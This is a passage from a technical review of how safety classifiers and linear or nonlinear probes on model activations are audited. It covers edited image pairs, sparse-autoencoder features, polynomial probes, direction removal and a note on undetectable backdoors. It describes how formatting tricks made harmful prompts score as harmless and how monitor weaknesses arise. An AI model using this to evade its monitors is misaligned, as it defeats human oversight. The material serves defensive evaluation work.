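| Model | Accuracy, LlavaGuard / pairs | True-positive rate, LlavaGuard / pairs | False-positive rate, LlavaGuard / pairs |
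|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.3% / 73.0% | 69.9% / 64.2% | 19% / 18% |
| GPT-4o | 68.1% / 63.1% | 46.2% / 39.2% | 10% / 13% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 66.9% / 63.2% | 44.5% / 37.0% | 11% / 11% |
| InternVL3 14B | 62.5% / 57.9% | 31.6% / 20.9% | 7% / 5% |

All eight models were less accurate on the pairs, by 3.3 points on average (the paper gives about 5). The likelier cause is that the unsafe pictures that remained after the editing process were harder than average. Helbling and colleagues instead attribute the drop to the similarity of the two pictures in each pair. But for seven of the eight models, extra misses on unsafe pictures account for nearly all of the drop, or more than all of it. Pairing can't explain those misses, because the unsafe picture in every pair is an unedited LlavaGuard picture.

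Scoring whole pairs gives better evidence than scoring each picture separately, because a model that ignores the changed detail gives both pictures the same answer and still gets one of them right. GPT-4o's error rates mean that it labelled both pictures correctly in only 26% to 39% of the pairs. The models' most common mistake was to call both pictures safe.

The encoder is partly responsible for these errors. Helbling and colleagues measured cosine similarity between image embeddings from the CLIP encoder of LLaVA 1.5, one of the eight models. The two images in a pair were more similar than LlavaGuard images and their nearest neighbours with the opposite label, and LLaVA made more errors on the more similar pairs. A small head on the same encoder would also have difficulty telling such images apart.

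Training on pairs of unsafe images and their edited, safe versions can also improve small heads. Helbling and colleagues trained linear heads on four frozen image encoders, including CLIP, with only 2 to 32 examples per class. Adding the safe versions to the training set raised F1 and AUROC on other LlavaGuard images. They plot the gain but don't state its size.

A small example shows why pairs help when data are scarce. Suppose an embedding has one coordinate for weapons and one for street scenes. The training set has one unsafe picture, an armed man in a street, at (1, 3), and one safe picture, a garden, at (0, 0). A head that uses the difference between them, (1, 3), as its direction relies mostly on the street. Adding a safe picture of the same street without the weapon, at (0, 3), moves the safe average to (0, 1.5) and the direction to (1, 1.5), which gives the weapon more weight relative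 to the street.

Every edited picture in the training data is safe, so a head could also learn to treat traces of editing as a sign of safety. That shortcut can't explain the gain, because the test pictures were unedited, but it would inflate scores if an auditor both trained and tested a head on pairs. Extra safe examples could explain part of the gain, because the paper does not report whether the heads trained without pairs had as many.

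### Rewriting activations as readable features

A changed score shows that a head responds to a detail, but an auditor must first think of the detail to test. Sparse autoencoders, which Fomin used to look for dataset shortcuts, can suggest candidates. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, describe the standard design. An encoder network turns an activation vector h into a long list of feature values z. A decoder rebuilds the vector as

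ĥ = b + Dz

where each column of the matrix D is the direction of one feature and b is a fixed vector. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on active features, commonly

|h − ĥ|² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

For example, suppose b is zero and three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (1.2, 1.6) is 1.2 times the first plus 1.6 times the second, or 2 times the third. Both combinations reconstruct it exactly, but the penalty is 2.8λ for using the first two features and 2λ for using only the third, so training favours the third. A person or a language model then labels each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

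In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic published *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, an early and preliminary test of heads trained on such features. They trained one logistic regression on the features and another on the raw activations to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to biological weapons. On synthetic prompts, the features did about as well as the raw activations or slightly better. On human-written prompts, the raw activations did slightly better in the test on Claude 3 Sonnet. Bricken and colleagues called raw activations a strong baseline and suggested using them where accuracy matters most.

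The features had a clearer advantage on prompts translated into other languages or written in an encoding such as base64, with an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.90. Inspecting the features also revealed a shortcut. One feature with a large weight towards "harmless" responded to a style of formatting instruction that was unrelated to biology but more common in the harmless training prompts. Bricken and colleagues altered 300 harmful prompts to activate this feature, and both heads then scored almost all of them as harmless, so the weakness found in the readable head was also present in the unreadable one.

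The features do not hold everything a head can use. Bricken and colleagues trained another classifier on only the part of each activation that the autoencoder failed to rebuild, and it performed about as well as the one on features. This matters for interventions. An auditor who changes feature values from z to z′ should, as Lamsiyah and colleagues explain, compute

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Replacing h with the rebuilt vector would also discard the leftover part, and the auditor could mistake the effect of that loss for the effect of the feature.

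### What later comparisons found

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison, on 113 classification datasets, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* For each dataset, they chose the head that did best on validation data, first from five conventional kinds and then from those five plus feature-based heads. With ample, balanced data, they chose a feature-based head for 14 datasets when that option was available, and average test performance was slightly lower than with conventional heads alone. Adding feature-based heads also brought no average gain when examples were scarce or classes were unbalanced.

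Kantamneni and colleagues also suggest why Anthropic's result was more favourable. Bricken and colleagues had summarised each prompt by the highest value of each feature, and of each raw coordinate, over all its tokens. Taking the highest value works poorly for raw activations, because a single coordinate seldom means anything by itself. In a test on 60 datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues found that features pooled this way beat raw activations from the last token 19.6% of the time. When the comparison also included a raw-activation head that weights tokens by attention, the figure fell to 8.7%.

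The advantage on translated text did not generalise. On eight datasets with altered test prompts, feature-based heads often did worse than logistic regression. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French. Anthropic's autoencoder was trained on far more biology text than usual, which may have given it features better suited to the task.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well sparse autoencoders detect harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompts, the task most relevant here. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, and the team gave basic research on them a lower priority. Two of the researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, so the two results are not fully independent.

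Features remain useful for finding problems in a dataset, though a plain classifier head can sometimes do this too. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82 but responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop. They could have found this flaw without an autoencoder, because a logistic regression applied to 2.8 million tokens of other text also gave its highest scores to punctuation.

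Feature labels can also be wrong. One feature detected references to Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore consider a label weak evidence if only selected examples support it, and recommend testing it on near misses. They also warn that a property may be present even when a feature for it is inactive, since other features may encode it.

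A head can be interpretable without an autoencoder. In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) built one from 39 named measurements, such as how far a prompt lies on the unsafe side of a boundary in the last layer. Its AUROC averaged 0.955 across nine language models, compared with 0.954 for a head that combines the raw scores of all layers. The measurements show that a prompt's position relative to the boundary matters far more than how the prompt moves from layer to layer, but not which subjects or phrases put it on the unsafe side.

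### Which coordinates act together

The quadratic probe that solved the BlueDot puzzle belongs to a wider family. The safety monitors in *Beyond Linear Probes*, called truncated polynomial classifiers, have the form

score(z) = w₀ + w·z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ, with k running from 2 to n

Here z is the average activation over a prompt's tokens, each uₖᵣ is a trained direction, and λₖᵣ is its weight. The experiments used powers up to 5 and 64 directions for each power. Training starts with an ordinary linear probe and adds one power at a time, leaving the earlier terms unchanged, so an operator can stop after any term.

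WildGuardMix, the benchmark for these heads, has about 87,000 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts, many of them written to get past safety systems. The table gives F1 on the test prompts, averaged over five training runs.

| Language model | Linear | Quadratic | Multilayer network | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.0 | 88.8 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.5 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
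| gpt-oss-20b | 86.7 | 87.1 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.2 | 84.8 | 83.8 | 84.5 |

The polynomial head beat the linear one by 0.04 to 1.35 points, and on Llama the simpler quadratic head did even better. These differences are small for a test set of this size. All the heads scored 95 to 98 on validation prompts drawn from the training data, but about ten points lower on the test set, a drop many times larger than the differences between heads.

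The advantage over a multilayer network is that an auditor can calculate exactly how much each pair of coordinates contributes. For the quadratic term, coordinates i and j together add

cᵢⱼ = 2 (Σᵣ λᵣ uᵢᵣ uⱼᵣ) zᵢ zⱼ

Suppose there is one direction, (1, −1), with a weight of 1. For z = (2, 1), the term is (2 − 1)² = 1. The first coordinate adds 4 to the score and the second adds 1, but their interaction subtracts 4, which cancels most of the increase.

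On a real prompt, the exact breakdown of the score explains little. For a request for weapon-building instructions, Gemma's head gave a raw score of 18.11, and the two strongest coordinate pairs shown added 0.005 each, or 0.03% of the total. More than 5,000 coordinates form over 12 million pairs, and a single coordinate usually has no clear meaning. *Beyond Linear Probes* acknowledges the problem and suggests applying the polynomial to sparse-autoencoder features instead.

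### Does the language model need the direction?

A linear head's score is w·z, so it always depends on the direction w. The language model itself may or may not use that direction. This matters if an operator wants to change the model's behaviour along w, or claims that the probe reads the model's own judgement of harm. It matters less for a filter that only flags inputs.

*A necessity check for linear safety probes*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes three uses of a direction d of length 1. A probe detects a property by computing d·h, where h is the model's activation vector. A developer steers the model by subtracting a multiple of d from h as the model writes. Silencing removes the whole component of h along d, much as the simplest form of concept erasure does. If the behaviour continues after silencing, the post concludes that the model was not using d.

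The author used both the difference between two averages and logistic regression to find directions for refusal and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). According to the post, every direction detected its property and could steer the model, but some did not suppress that property.

| Model and behaviour | Removing the difference of averages | Removing the logistic-regression direction |
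|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, refusal | silenced | silenced |
| Gemma 2, refusal | not silenced (up 3 points) | silenced |
| Llama 3, sycophancy | silenced | no effect |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | not silenced | not silenced at three of four checkpoints |

The post's explanation is that a difference of averages also picks up traits that happen to accompany the behaviour, such as formality. The author corrected for this by first removing the direction in which examples with the same label vary most, similar to how Schwarz's whitening reduces the influence of topic. On Gemma 2, silencing the corrected direction lowered refusals by 17 points.

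This explanation is incomplete. Belrose and colleagues showed that after the difference of averages is removed, no linear classifier can distinguish the two groups in the activations used to compute that difference. If Gemma still refused, its refusal must have depended on something else, such as another layer, another token or a nonlinear signal.

The measurements are also limited evidence because they come from a forum post by one independent researcher. The post's text gives every direction an AUROC of at least 0.91, but its table lists one at 0.49. It refers to four model families but names only three. Its rule for predicting which direction will silence a behaviour was right in all 22 cases, but the author chose the rule's cut-off using those same cases, so it still needs a test on new models and behaviours. The observation that how well a direction detects a behaviour can differ from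 how well it silences it is credible, partly because it agrees with the probing studies described in the last section.

Jiang (2026) challenges the test in *Refit the Probe*. Suppose a model stores a yes-or-no property y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe uses only the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe reads y just as well. The model's behaviour collapses if it uses the first copy and doesn't change if it uses the second. The property is still present in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model needs it.

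Jiang found this pattern in small networks trained on tasks such as tracking whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. On that task and a related one, the networks lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy when Jiang removed one direction. Jiang then removed more directions one at a time until new probes failed or the process reached a limit. In nine of ten cases, the networks lost 78% to 98% of their accuracy above chance, compared with at most 4% when the same number of random directions were removed. These networks were not safety classifiers, and the method removes only information that a linear probe can detect.

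The double-copy example also suggests why the post's two directions behaved differently. The difference of averages for h = (y, y) points along both coordinates, so removing it deletes both copies, while logistic regression may use only one. That would fit the result for sycophancy but not the result for refusal on Gemma.

Auditors can apply similar tests to the head alone. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) tested a logistic regression that detects AI-written text from 9,216 activation values. A new head limited to about 50 of these values was 86% to 97% accurate, while the full head was 90% to 99% accurate. But replacing the selected values with their averages barely affected the full head.

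Copying the selected values from AI-written texts into human ones changed the full head's answer in 1% to 8% of cases, 10 to 16 times as often as copying random sets of values. Blicharz and Grunwald overstate this result when they call the selected values sufficient to drive the prediction, since at least 91% of the answers stayed the same. The signal is spread over so many values that a head can work with only a few of them but doesn't depend on any particular ones.

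### Evidence and cost

| Test | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited pairs | the score responds to the changed detail | details nobody thought to change | the classifier's answers, an image editor and manual review |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | which labelled features a head weights heavily | whether the labels are right, and what the features omit | activations and an autoencoder for that model |
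| Polynomial terms | exactly how much each pair adds to a score | what the coordinates mean | activations and labelled prompts |
| Removing directions | the model's behaviour depends on what was removed | whether other copies remain, and whether the edit created an unnatural state | the ability to alter and rerun the model |

The edited-pair test is the only one of these that an outsider can run on a hosted service. The pairs take a lot of work to make. Producing the 1,510 pairs in SafetyPairs took three days on four data-centre graphics cards, which is about 11 minutes of processor time per pair, plus manual review. Testing another classifier on existing pairs requires only 3,020 new scores.

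Most of the work in building a head on autoencoder features is training the autoencoder. Public autoencoders exist for some Gemma and Llama models, and an auditor who uses one only has to fit a logistic regression. The polynomial head needs no autoencoder and has at most about 0.005% as many parameters as Gemma 3 27B.

A removal test on a head alone takes a little arithmetic on stored embeddings, but to test a language model's behaviour, the auditor has to generate and grade new replies for every direction tested. Jiang's check adds one more probe per test, which is little enough work to do every time.

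Inspection cannot rule out every deliberately planted flaw. Goldwasser and co-authors proved in 2022 that, if certain cryptographic problems are hard to solve, whoever trains some kinds of model can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find, even with full access to the weights.
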